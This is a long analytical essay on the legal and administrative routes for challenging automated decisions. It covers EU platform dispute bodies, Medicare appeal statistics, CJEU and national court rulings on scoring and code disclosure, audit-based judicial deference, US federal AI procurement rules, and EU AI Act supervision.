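Some platforms may be unable to cooperate rather than unwilling. They have told the centre that they cannot locate the content, and *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, explains that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems. The Austrian dispute body blamed a complicated sign-up process for difficulties in about 44% of its admissible cases. Whatever the cause, a platform that sends nothing formally loses the case but keeps its decision in place. By contrast, a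 Medicare Advantage plan that upholds a refusal must by law hand over the file, and the reviewer can then order it to cover the care.

### How often platforms comply

The most detailed figures on compliance come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. In 2025, platforms ended up handling the content the way User Rights thought they should in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms.

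These percentages are generous because they include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change, and cases where the platform backed down before any ruling. A stricter measure is how often complainants got what they wanted, which was in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta. User Rights employees wrote the article with employees of a company that sells moderation software, so both groups have an interest in platforms taking the system seriously. Still, it is hard to see how that interest would produce such a large gap between TikTok and Meta.

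Appeals Centre Europe has no comparable rate, because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did with its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil-society groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The DSA puts some indirect pressure on platforms. They must publish the share of these decisions they implement, and the law lists implementing them as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create.

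Meta does accept binding rulings from the Oversight Board, which it set up and funds through a trust. It has committed itself to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board's authority rests on Meta's own commitments rather than on a statute, and its broader policy recommendations are only advice. The Board chooses its cases and takes a tiny number that raise difficult questions for many users, so an ordinary user with an ordinary complaint will almost certainly not get a hearing. The same user can get a decision from an Article 21 body, but Meta will probably not follow it.

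### Why a high overturn rate is hard to read

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that a body changes. Medicare Advantage plans overturned about 81% of the refusals that people appealed in 2024. This rate leaves out the refusals that nobody appealed, so it does not show that about 81% of all refusals were wrong or that appeals work.

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 10,000 requests, patients appeal 10% of these refusals, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those appealed. The reviewer would correct 800 of the 1,000 appealed refusals, leaving 9,200 wrong refusals in place. Of these, 9,000 were never appealed and 200 were wrongly upheld on appeal. A perfect reviewer would correct another 200, whereas doubling the share of patients who appeal would lead to another 800 corrections.

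The cases that people appeal are unlikely to be typical. A doctor with a strong file and a determined patient is more likely to appeal than one who half agrees with the insurer. If so, the overturn rate should fall as people appeal more of the weaker cases. The inspector general's figures for care after a hospital stay fit this pattern. People appealed 18% of refusals for skilled nursing facilities, and insurers reversed 95% of the refusals appealed. For inpatient rehabilitation, people appealed 31% and insurers reversed 43% of those, and for long-term care hospitals both figures were 36%.

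However, three services are a small sample, and they differ in cost and in the kind of patient they treat. The comparison between insurers does not fit the pattern neatly either. Kaiser's members appealed the smallest share of refusals in 2024, and its overturn rate was also the lowest, at 51%.

Selection affects the European figures as well. The three civil-society groups, which know the platforms' rules and were looking for violations, supplied about half of the cases in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed content that a platform had left up. The centre agreed with the groups 68% of the time, and with one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, 84% of the time. These rates show that platforms leave up a good deal of content that breaks their own rules, but not what share of all reported posts they misjudge.

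A reversal may not mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later sent with the appeal. Or the insurer may have given in to protect its star rating. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals for skilled nursing facilities. A company that reverses nearly every appealed refusal may hardly be weighing the cases. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The insurer at 14% might make better first decisions, or it might be less willing to reverse them.

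Changes in how often patients win appeals are also hard to interpret. In New York state, patients won 38% of appeals against insurers' refusals in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025, Healthcare Dive reports. Insurers may have made worse decisions, or patients and doctors may have learned to write better appeals.

### What a random audit would add

An auditor could avoid the selection problem by sampling refusals at random, whether or not anyone appealed them. The inspector general did something close to this in an earlier review and found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests in the sample met Medicare's coverage rules, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for the care sector.

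The 13% and the 81% can both be right. At the 2024 rates, people appeal between 11 and 12 of every 100 refusals, and the plans reverse about nine. If 13 of the 100 were wrong, including those nine, only about four wrong refusals would remain among the roughly 88 that nobody appealed. At that rate, about 150,000 of the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed in 2024 would be wrong. If 81% of them were wrong instead, the total would be 2.9 million.

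The true number could be anywhere in that range, or outside it. The 13% comes from an earlier year, and the auditors applied Medicare's rules to the case files, whereas a plan can reverse its own refusal for any reason. But a new audit would not need to be large to narrow the range. With a random sample of 1,000 refusals that nobody appealed, an auditor could estimate the share of wrong ones to within about 3 percentage points either way, which is easily enough to tell 4% from 81%.

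The auditor should judge each case twice, first on the file the insurer had and then with any records the doctor could have added. The first judgement would show how often the insurer misread the evidence, and the second how often a patient went without care because of missing paperwork. The reviewers should not know whether the insurer later reversed the refusal. If insurers had to disclose whether software had recommended each refusal, the audit could also compare error rates with and without software. The data that CMS plans to collect will not allow this comparison.

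## What courts examine and what they can order

A company that ignores a court's order to produce documents risks a penalty, whereas Meta faces little consequence if it declines to send Appeals Centre Europe a disputed post. Courts can also annul a decision, which removes its legal effect, and they can often award damages. A tribunal might restore the housing benefit of the woman in the example, but if her landlord evicted her in the meantime, she would probably have to go to court for compensation.

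A court's reading of the law can also bind judges in later cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law but does not decide the national dispute. The national court pauses its case, sends the CJEU a question and then applies the answer. That answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

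Most people never reach court, because litigation is slow and can be expensive, and a claimant usually has to finish the ordinary appeals first. When a case does get there, judges mostly confine themselves to the dispute in front of them, and much depends on whether they treat the computer's output as a decision at all.

### When a score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

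Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes an automated decision must give the person affected "meaningful information about the logic involved". If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, it did not owe OQ this information, and the lender could not provide it because lenders generally do not know how the score is made.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) closed this gap. The CJEU read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated, and the German court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The score was therefore itself a decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring, even if nobody complains, unless an exception applies. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's scoring law could supply the exception, because that law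 regulated how companies use a score, not how they calculate it.

The ruling depends heavily on how lenders use scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU started from the German court's description of how lenders rely on them. A bank that weighs the score against an applicant's income and savings, and often lends despite a low score, may well fall outside the ruling. The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow the score before its reliance counts as strong.

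In the housing benefit case, the best evidence would be the city's log. If officials confirmed nearly every decision to stop benefits once a score crossed the threshold, the woman could argue that the score, not the official's signature, was the decision. Her argument would extend the SCHUFA ruling, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations and the CJEU was worried that an explanation could get lost between them. Still, it is hard to distinguish an official who signs everything from a bank that refuses everyone with a low score.

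### What the person affected must be told

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the check to her. The agency challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019, and that ruling became final. The agency then gave CK no further information, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused to act because it thought the agency had already explained enough.

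CK went to court again. The judges had reason to be suspicious because the information the agency had given her suggested that her credit was very good. They appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

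The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) did not adopt that list, but it gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form they can understand. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. It may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For the woman in the example, a letter might explain that her score would have stayed below the threshold if the payroll database had not listed a current job. She would then know what to dispute, which she might never have learned from the formula.

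But such a letter could be false, and she would have trouble finding out. The CJEU's rule on trade secrets helps a little. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the regulator or the court. The regulator or court, rather than the company, then weighs the interests and decides how much the claimant may see. An Austrian law had denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this because the interests must be weighed in each case.

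The claimant must then trust an official who has read a file that she may never see. The ruling is also likely to raise further questions about when and how companies should consult the regulator, and to create more work for regulators, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. This work could be considerable, given that the Viennese court needed an outside expert for a single score.

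### When outsiders may read the code

An explanation of one result does not show whether a program applies the law correctly to everyone. In 2009, Spain's government introduced a discount on electricity bills for an estimated 5 million poorer households. After a court ruling in 2016 led to stricter rules, everyone who received the discount had to register again by the end of 2018, according to the free-software group FSFE (2026). A program called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify. The electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a yes, a no, or a message that it could not complete the check. It gives a reason only when it could not complete the check.

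Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. The national transparency council gave it the technical specification and the test results but not the code, and two courts agreed with the council. The second court, in 2024, relied on a report by the official whose department ran the system. He warned that someone who studied the code could find an unknown weakness and gain access to records of people's incomes, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. The court also considered BOSCO a mere tool, since a household that was refused could still challenge that decision.

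Spain's Supreme Court reversed this in September 2025. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), it found that the government had not described the security risks in enough detail, and that publishing code can also make a program safer. It was not persuaded by the argument about challenging refusals, because households that never learn why BOSCO refused them will find it hard to complain, and an automatic system repeats any error many times. A description of how the program was supposed to work was not enough, because Civio needed the code to check whether the program's instructions matched the legal conditions for the discount. The court therefore annulled the council's decision and ordered the government to hand over the code.

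This is consistent with the CJEU's ruling seven months earlier that an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, because CK and Civio needed different information. CK wanted to contest one refusal and needed a short explanation. Civio, a watchdog with programmers, needed the full code because it wanted to compare a whole program with the law.

BOSCO was also easy to inspect in one respect, because it applies written eligibility rules and a reader can compare its code with the regulations. When a system has learned to score fraud from past cases, its code may consist largely of standard routines, and an outsider would also need the trained model and probably the data. Nobody could learn from any program's code that one woman's payroll record was out of date. Private suppliers may also resist disclosure more successfully than a ministry, since Civio relied on a law about public information.

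### How long it takes to win, and what the winner gets

OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018. The CJEU answered in December 2023, and her case then went back to the German court. CK waited more than five years after her first victory for the CJEU to clarify what the agency owed her. Civio's case took almost seven years, and both lower courts ordered the foundation to pay costs before the Supreme Court let each side bear its own. Even then, Civio did not have the code at the end of 2025, according to its review of that year.

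None of these judgments established whether BOSCO had wrongly refused any household, because the courts were not asked to decide that. Civio (2025) calls the ruling a precedent, and other groups can now cite it, but the order gives access only to Civio. Someone still has to read the code, find any errors, and persuade the ministry or another court to act on them.

A court that finds a program unlawful faces a difficult choice about the decisions the program has already produced. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a 2026 article by the US law professor Nicholas Caputo, gives the example of a system that has handled masses of benefit claims. Annulling every decision could leave millions of people waiting for a new one, including many whom the fault did not affect. The article therefore often favors sending the matter back to the agency while the decisions stay in force, or issuing an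 order that targets one fault. Annulment may still be necessary if the system systematically refused people who qualified. The article would also let courts order outside audits or changes to how an agency buys software.

### How closely judges look

The CJEU held that a regulator's binding decision on a complaint is open to full judicial review, so the German court could reach its own view of whether SCHUFA had broken the law. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that a court could check only whether the regulator had dealt properly with OQ's complaint, and not whether the regulator's answer was right.

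English courts usually give public authorities more discretion. The leading case on what an official must find out before deciding is *Tameside*, from the 1970s, which did not involve computers. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, which the previous council had agreed to replace. The education minister doubted that the council could select pupils in time, particularly as teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the old plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not done so, because he never established whether the council could select pupils tolerably well without the teachers.

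Huq would apply this duty to officials who act on an AI recommendation. He argues that they should look into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable enough to use. The authority needs to know more when it depends more heavily on the recommendation.

Claimants face a difficulty because very little inquiry may be enough. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court explained that the authority decides what to investigate. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, so showing that further inquiry would have been sensible does not help much. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a system,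 information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

Huq's version would not require judges to adopt a new test, but it may also achieve less. A city might satisfy the court with the supplier's accuracy figures, even if they didn't come from claimants like its own. Its position would be weaker if it had no figures. If an English council considered its errors too marginal to count, as the Dutch city with the Avola program did, it would have to explain how it knew that. The woman whose payments stopped might do better to dispute the facts. The payroll record was the main evidence against her, and one letter would have been enough to ask her about the job.

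A US court went further and examined the formula used to make the decisions. Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions, and a formula set each person's budget. People whose budgets fell could not find out why, and the state at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. The recipients sued in 2012. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that Idaho had violated the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which forbids the government to take away this kind of benefit without a fair procedure.

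The lawsuit revealed that state officials had discarded many of the past records they meant to base the formula on because the records were incomplete or contained errors. The remaining records were a poor basis for predicting anyone's needs. The judge found the resulting budgets arbitrary. He also found that people could not properly contest a figure that nobody had explained to them. He ordered the state to repair the formula, test it regularly and give better notices. An injunction had protected the claimants' budgets in the meantime, which was important because the case took four years.

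Judges can sometimes assess the quality of a decision-making tool if they can compel disclosure and the claimants can afford experts. It probably helped that Idaho's formula was simple enough for an expert to analyze. A large machine-learning model would be harder to analyze.

### Whether courts should trust an audit

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Courts could not put all 445 through a lawsuit like Idaho's. To address this, Caputo proposes "deference to audit". An agency would have to document its system, measure how well it performs, test how it fails, monitor it in use, log changes and have an independent party verify that it met the set standards. If the agency did this, the court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Judges would be more sceptical of an agency that skipped the audit.

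Caputo thinks audits are better than asking the agency for reasons. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its output, so an agency that repeats the explanation hasn't shown why the model produced that output. One audit of a benefits program could also be used in thousands of appeals, whereas agencies now accumulate paperwork in case somebody sues.

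A claimant could still rebut the presumption and win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed, but a general complaint that computers are untrustworthy would fail. The people in Idaho would arguably have met this standard, since their case rested on specific faults in the data, but they found those faults only after getting the formula. If an agency could claim deference and also keep its evidence secret, hardly anyone could rebut the presumption. Caputo would address this by letting courts order confidential disclosure to the claimant's experts, which would solve the problem only for claimants who have experts.

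The more basic objection is that the court would rely on people whose work it cannot check, as Caputo concedes. An incompetent audit would then be worse for a claimant than no audit, because it would turn an agency's unproven assertion into a legal presumption.

Caputo accepts that outside auditors such as the Government Accountability Office would need more technical staff. For the most important systems, he suggests a central reviewer, perhaps inside the White House's Office of Management and Budget. His own account of recent law makes that location look doubtful. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A White House reviewer would answer to the same president as the agency it was reviewing, and a president who wanted a program to keep running could presumably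 tell the reviewer so. The Government Accountability Office is a safer choice because it works for Congress, though the article also describes a government that is cutting its expert staff while it adopts AI faster.

At present, judges who cannot assess a system and have no audit to consult may defer to the agency. Even a weak audit, if honest, could give a claimant's lawyer a starting point for a challenge. It would make sense for the strength of the presumption to depend on the auditor, with little or no presumption for an in-house report and a stronger one for a report by an outside body that the agency did not choose and cannot dismiss. Caputo would require agencies to update their documentation after any material change, so the court could also ask whether the audit covered the version of the program that made the decision.

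Even a good audit measures a system's performance across many cases. A program that is right 98% of the time may generally deserve a court's trust, but the claimant's case may be among the 2% it gets wrong. Caputo's presumption covers the technical components of a decision, so it should not stop a judge from asking whether the claimant had a job. Agencies will have an incentive to argue that the program's input data are one of those components.

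## Government buyers and the contracts they control

Courts usually examine a computer system only after it has harmed someone who can bring a claim. The contracting authority, the public body that buys the system, can test it before it affects anyone, and can later demand repairs or switch it off. But the authority may have to negotiate, and pay extra, for any power it left out of the contract. It is also less impartial than a judge, because it chose the system and may be counting on the savings.

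### What a buyer can demand at each stage

A buyer has the most leverage during the tender, while several suppliers are still competing for the work. If the city in the housing benefit example were buying its fraud-scoring program again, it could require every bidder to describe the program's training data and promise to explain individual scores. Before accepting a program, the city could test it on old claims whose correct outcomes officials already know, including some from people who had recently left a job. It could refuse to pay if the program scored too many of those people as likely frauds.

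Once the program is in use, the city needs access to the logs, or it cannot tell which score led to which letter. It needs audit rights so that its own staff or an outside expert can run new tests. It also needs notice of changes to the model, because earlier tests are poor evidence about a changed version. A right to suspend the program lets the city ignore the scores while it investigates a fault, and a right to terminate lets it leave the contract. Both rights are of little use if the city no longer has the staff to assess claims without the program.

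US federal agencies work from a more detailed list in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum by the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum, known as M-25-22, covers tenders issued since 30 September 2025 and later renewals of older contracts. It does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

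| Stage | What agencies must do | What agencies should do or consider |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Disclose any likely high-impact use, when practicable, and the documentation the supplier will owe | Ask for terms that make it easier to change supplier |
| Selection | Test the systems on offer, as far as practicable | Build a test environment on government networks |
| Contract | Secure the right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly, with enough access and time | Make new versions meet performance standards, and return to the old version if they fail |
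| New AI features | Nothing specific | Require the supplier to give notice first |
| Retirement | Nothing specific | Set criteria for ending use, and plan the transfer of data |

The memorandum's strongest terms are those on testing. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use its own test data, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the system to pass. The agency may let the supplier do the testing instead, but must then ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify, if practicable. A contract must not stop the agency from sharing the results internally, but the memorandum does not give claimants a right to see them.

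The weakest part covers updates, because agencies need only consider asking for notice of new features. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since gone further for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor has seven calendar days to report any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

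The contractor must first notice that a change is harmful, and some harmful changes would not look that way. Yorke's experiment showed that a new configuration can be about as accurate as the old one and still send reviewers far fewer cases under the same threshold. A contractor that switched could truthfully report that accuracy had held up, while the buyer's staff stopped seeing nearly all the doubtful cases. A buyer that wants to catch this has to ask for notice of every configuration change or monitor the number of cases reaching its reviewers.

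*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that contractors must disclose a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. The override matters because commercial software often comes with standard terms that the customer accepts by clicking. But the clause covers only products in which a language model is a material feature. A fraud score built with older statistical methods would fall outside it, even if the score caused many people to lose money.

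Leaving a contract can also be expensive. If the government terminates because the contractor is at fault, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the affected order's value. On a $10 million order, the agency would pay anything above $2.5 million. The June draft also required the agency to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Suspension is the quicker remedy for a dangerous fault, as long as the agency can do the work some other way.

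Reviewers can examine only the logs that someone has kept. In August, the National Archives advised that agencies need not apply records retention rules when staff use AI for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). If agencies read that phrase broadly, an official might rely on a chatbot's summary of a claimant's file and leave no record for a later reviewer.

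### Who can enforce the terms

The buyer enforces the contract against the supplier, and the supplier enforces matching terms against its subcontractors. A company that lost the tender can often challenge how the buyer ran it. A person whose housing benefit was stopped can normally do none of these things, because she did not sign the contract and courts are reluctant to treat members of the public as its intended beneficiaries. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let public health clinics sue drug companies for overcharging them, even though the companies had signed agreements with the government that capped the prices.

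Without this rule, each of 100,000 claimants could sue over a missed performance target. Suppliers would then charge for the risk or decline to bid, and the city could no longer settle a dispute by agreeing on a repair. But the rule leaves claimants dependent on a buyer that may not want to admit it bought a bad system. The city also has little financial reason to complain to its supplier if the system saved it money by wrongly stopping benefits.

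The woman may still be able to use the contract as evidence. If she learned that the city had a right to test the program every quarter and never did, she could argue in court that the city had failed to make reasonable inquiries. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a more direct role for the public when a model changes. Some updates effectively amend the rule that an agency applies, and under the proposal the agency would have to go through a new legal process before adopting them. A notice that now goes only to a contracting officer could then lead to a public notice.

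### Federal rules for high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a second memorandum of the same date known as M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI, whether they bought it or built it. Under it, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to qualify, including detecting fraud in government services, deciding whether someone can keep a benefit and allocating care in public health insurance. An official who thinks a listed use does not qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

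Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put seven minimum practices in place for high-impact uses:

- testing before launch, if necessary by sending the system queries when the supplier withholds the code
- a written impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review and a named official must sign
- continued monitoring for harm and for changes in the system or its data
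- training for the staff who operate it
- suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that does not comply must safely stop using the AI, but the chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where they can.

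The appeal provision offers claimants limited protection. An agency can meet it by extending an existing appeal process, and a footnote states that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public. A claimant denied human review would have to find a right to it in another law. OMB can press the agency to comply, but it also wants agencies to adopt AI faster.

All of this applies only if the agency classifies the use as high-impact. Agencies gave that label to 445 of the 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory, or about 12%. The other 88% may well be mostly harmless tools for transcription or document search, but because agencies made the classification themselves, the total doesn't show how many consequential systems they left out of the high-impact category. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to contribute to the inventory.

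In federal hiring, whether a use of AI counts as high-impact can depend on the words "a principal basis". M-25-21 presumes that AI used in employment decisions is high-impact, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate applicants generally is not. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

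Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objects that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets the job, without being subject to any of the minimum practices. OPM's reasoning is also circular. It excuses the agency from testing the tool and monitoring its effects because it assumes that officials review the output independently. Green's survey found that people often cannot do this reliably, and the agency would have to do some testing to learn whether its own staff can. OPM does remind agencies that a high-impact label does not forbid them to use a tool.

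The two memoranda define the term differently. M-25-21 refers to "a principal basis" for a decision, while a footnote in M-25-22 refers to "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so an agency that wants the narrower reading can find it in M-25-22, the memorandum on buying.

Both memoranda were still on the White House list in July 2026, with no replacement shown. OMB has added to them. A December 2025 memorandum requires the AI that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that agencies must also amend existing contracts where possible. Since May 2026, chief information officers at most large agencies have had to report monthly to OMB on their technology programmes. They also advise the agency head on whether to continue, change or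 end each one, according to Mondaq's *OMB issues new policy on federal IT transparency and acquisition oversight*. This could alert someone with the power to cancel a failing system, but it may miss a programme that is on time and within budget yet wrongly refuses people.

### What suppliers tell public buyers

A buyer can only question what it knows about. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the FactSheet, a form that more than 300 US public bodies use to get basic facts from AI suppliers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local governments, wrote the form, which has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use.

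The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantial disclosure), then settled their disagreements. Suppliers were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on that question. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One supplier disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

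Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance. None of the suppliers that did report results had tested on public data, so a buyer could not easily repeat the test or compare two products. Even if a supplier's claim of 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" is true, a city cannot tell whether the tests included anyone like its own claimants.

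The interviews suggest that suppliers withhold detail for reasons beyond wanting to hide bad results. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, which suppliers use to advertise. They also fear that competitors will read any technical detail they give to a public body. Many build on another company's model and do not know what went into it. Some officials doubted that their agencies could interpret a detailed answer, and the coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete.

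The study scored how much suppliers disclosed in a mostly public document, so it does not show that their products are bad or that they tell serious buyers nothing more in private. One official described a supplier whose imperfect answers led to a useful exchange because the supplier trusted the agency not to use them against it. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the form to start a conversation, and evaluating products through independent audits, pilots or tests. A buyer could also ask for the missing figures confidentially and make them a condition of the contract. This would address suppliers' fear of disclosing information to competitors, but it would not help when a supplier doesn't know enough about the model it builds on.

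### A contractor that earns more when Medicare pays less

How a buyer pays its contractor can matter more than any reporting duty. In January 2026, a six-year trial of AI screening in traditional Medicare, called WISeR, began in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the trial, technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis.

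A doctor can ask the company to approve a treatment in advance, or provide the treatment first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The software may help approve a request, but only a suitably licensed clinician can refuse one. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request with better evidence as often as necessary, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician.

Patients can still use the ordinary Medicare appeals, but only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it, because refusing a request in advance does not count as a decision on a claim. If neither the doctor nor the patient will risk the cost, the patient goes without the treatment and never reaches an independent reviewer. A member of a private Medicare Advantage plan, by contrast, can appeal before receiving care.

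The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves through their reviews. Democrats in Congress and doctors' groups object that this rewards refusals. If the share were 10%, a company would earn $1,000 by refusing a $10,000 operation and nothing by approving it. CMS, which runs Medicare, replies that it adjusts the payments for review quality and audits the companies, and that clinicians rather than software make the refusals.

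CMS's first two points are better than its third. The clinicians who refuse requests work for the companies that profit from refusals. Quality adjustments and audits could change what a company earns, but only if they detect wrong refusals that nobody contests. Total savings won't show which refusals were wrong, because Medicare saves the same amount whether a company stops a useless operation or a necessary one. CMS would need to audit a random sample of refusals to find the wrong ones, and ideally tie the companies' fees to the results.

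### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Contracts can also limit the buyer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not allow the US Department of Defense to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. When talks failed in February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage government systems. GSA's first draft of its AI clause followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls a "very public breakup".

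Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes with different routes of review. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation under one statute. She found that the government had likely punished the company unlawfully for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology in wartime than to the company's financial losses. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

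As the buyer, the government could act faster than Anthropic and had more power on the main point. It could drop a supplier within a day, while Anthropic needed about four weeks to win even a temporary order. That order restrained the punishment but did not oblige the department to keep buying Claude or to accept Anthropic's limits, and the department could still look for a supplier with fewer conditions. The people a ban on mass surveillance would protect were not parties to the contract or to either lawsuit, and could not have stopped Anthropic from trading the ban for a better deal.

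## Regulators and the division of AI supervision in the European Union

A regulator enforces a statute, so it can act against any organisation the statute covers, whereas a government buyer can enforce only the terms it negotiated with its own supplier. A tribunal hears a case only when someone appeals, and must then decide it, but a regulator can open an investigation on its own initiative. It can demand documents, inspect offices, order changes to a system and fine the company that runs it. However, it can usually also decline to pursue a complaint, and even a successful investigation may do nothing for the person who complained.

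### What a complaint to a regulator achieves

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling. Complainants have more rights under the GDPR. A data protection authority must tell them about the progress and outcome of their case, and they can take the authority to court, where judges review its decision in full, as the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case.

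Complainants have an even weaker position before the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted on 8 July to amend the AI Act, sets out the procedure. The AI Office can make a company explain its system and preserve its data, and its inspectors can copy records and seal premises. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company and order it to comply. It can then impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

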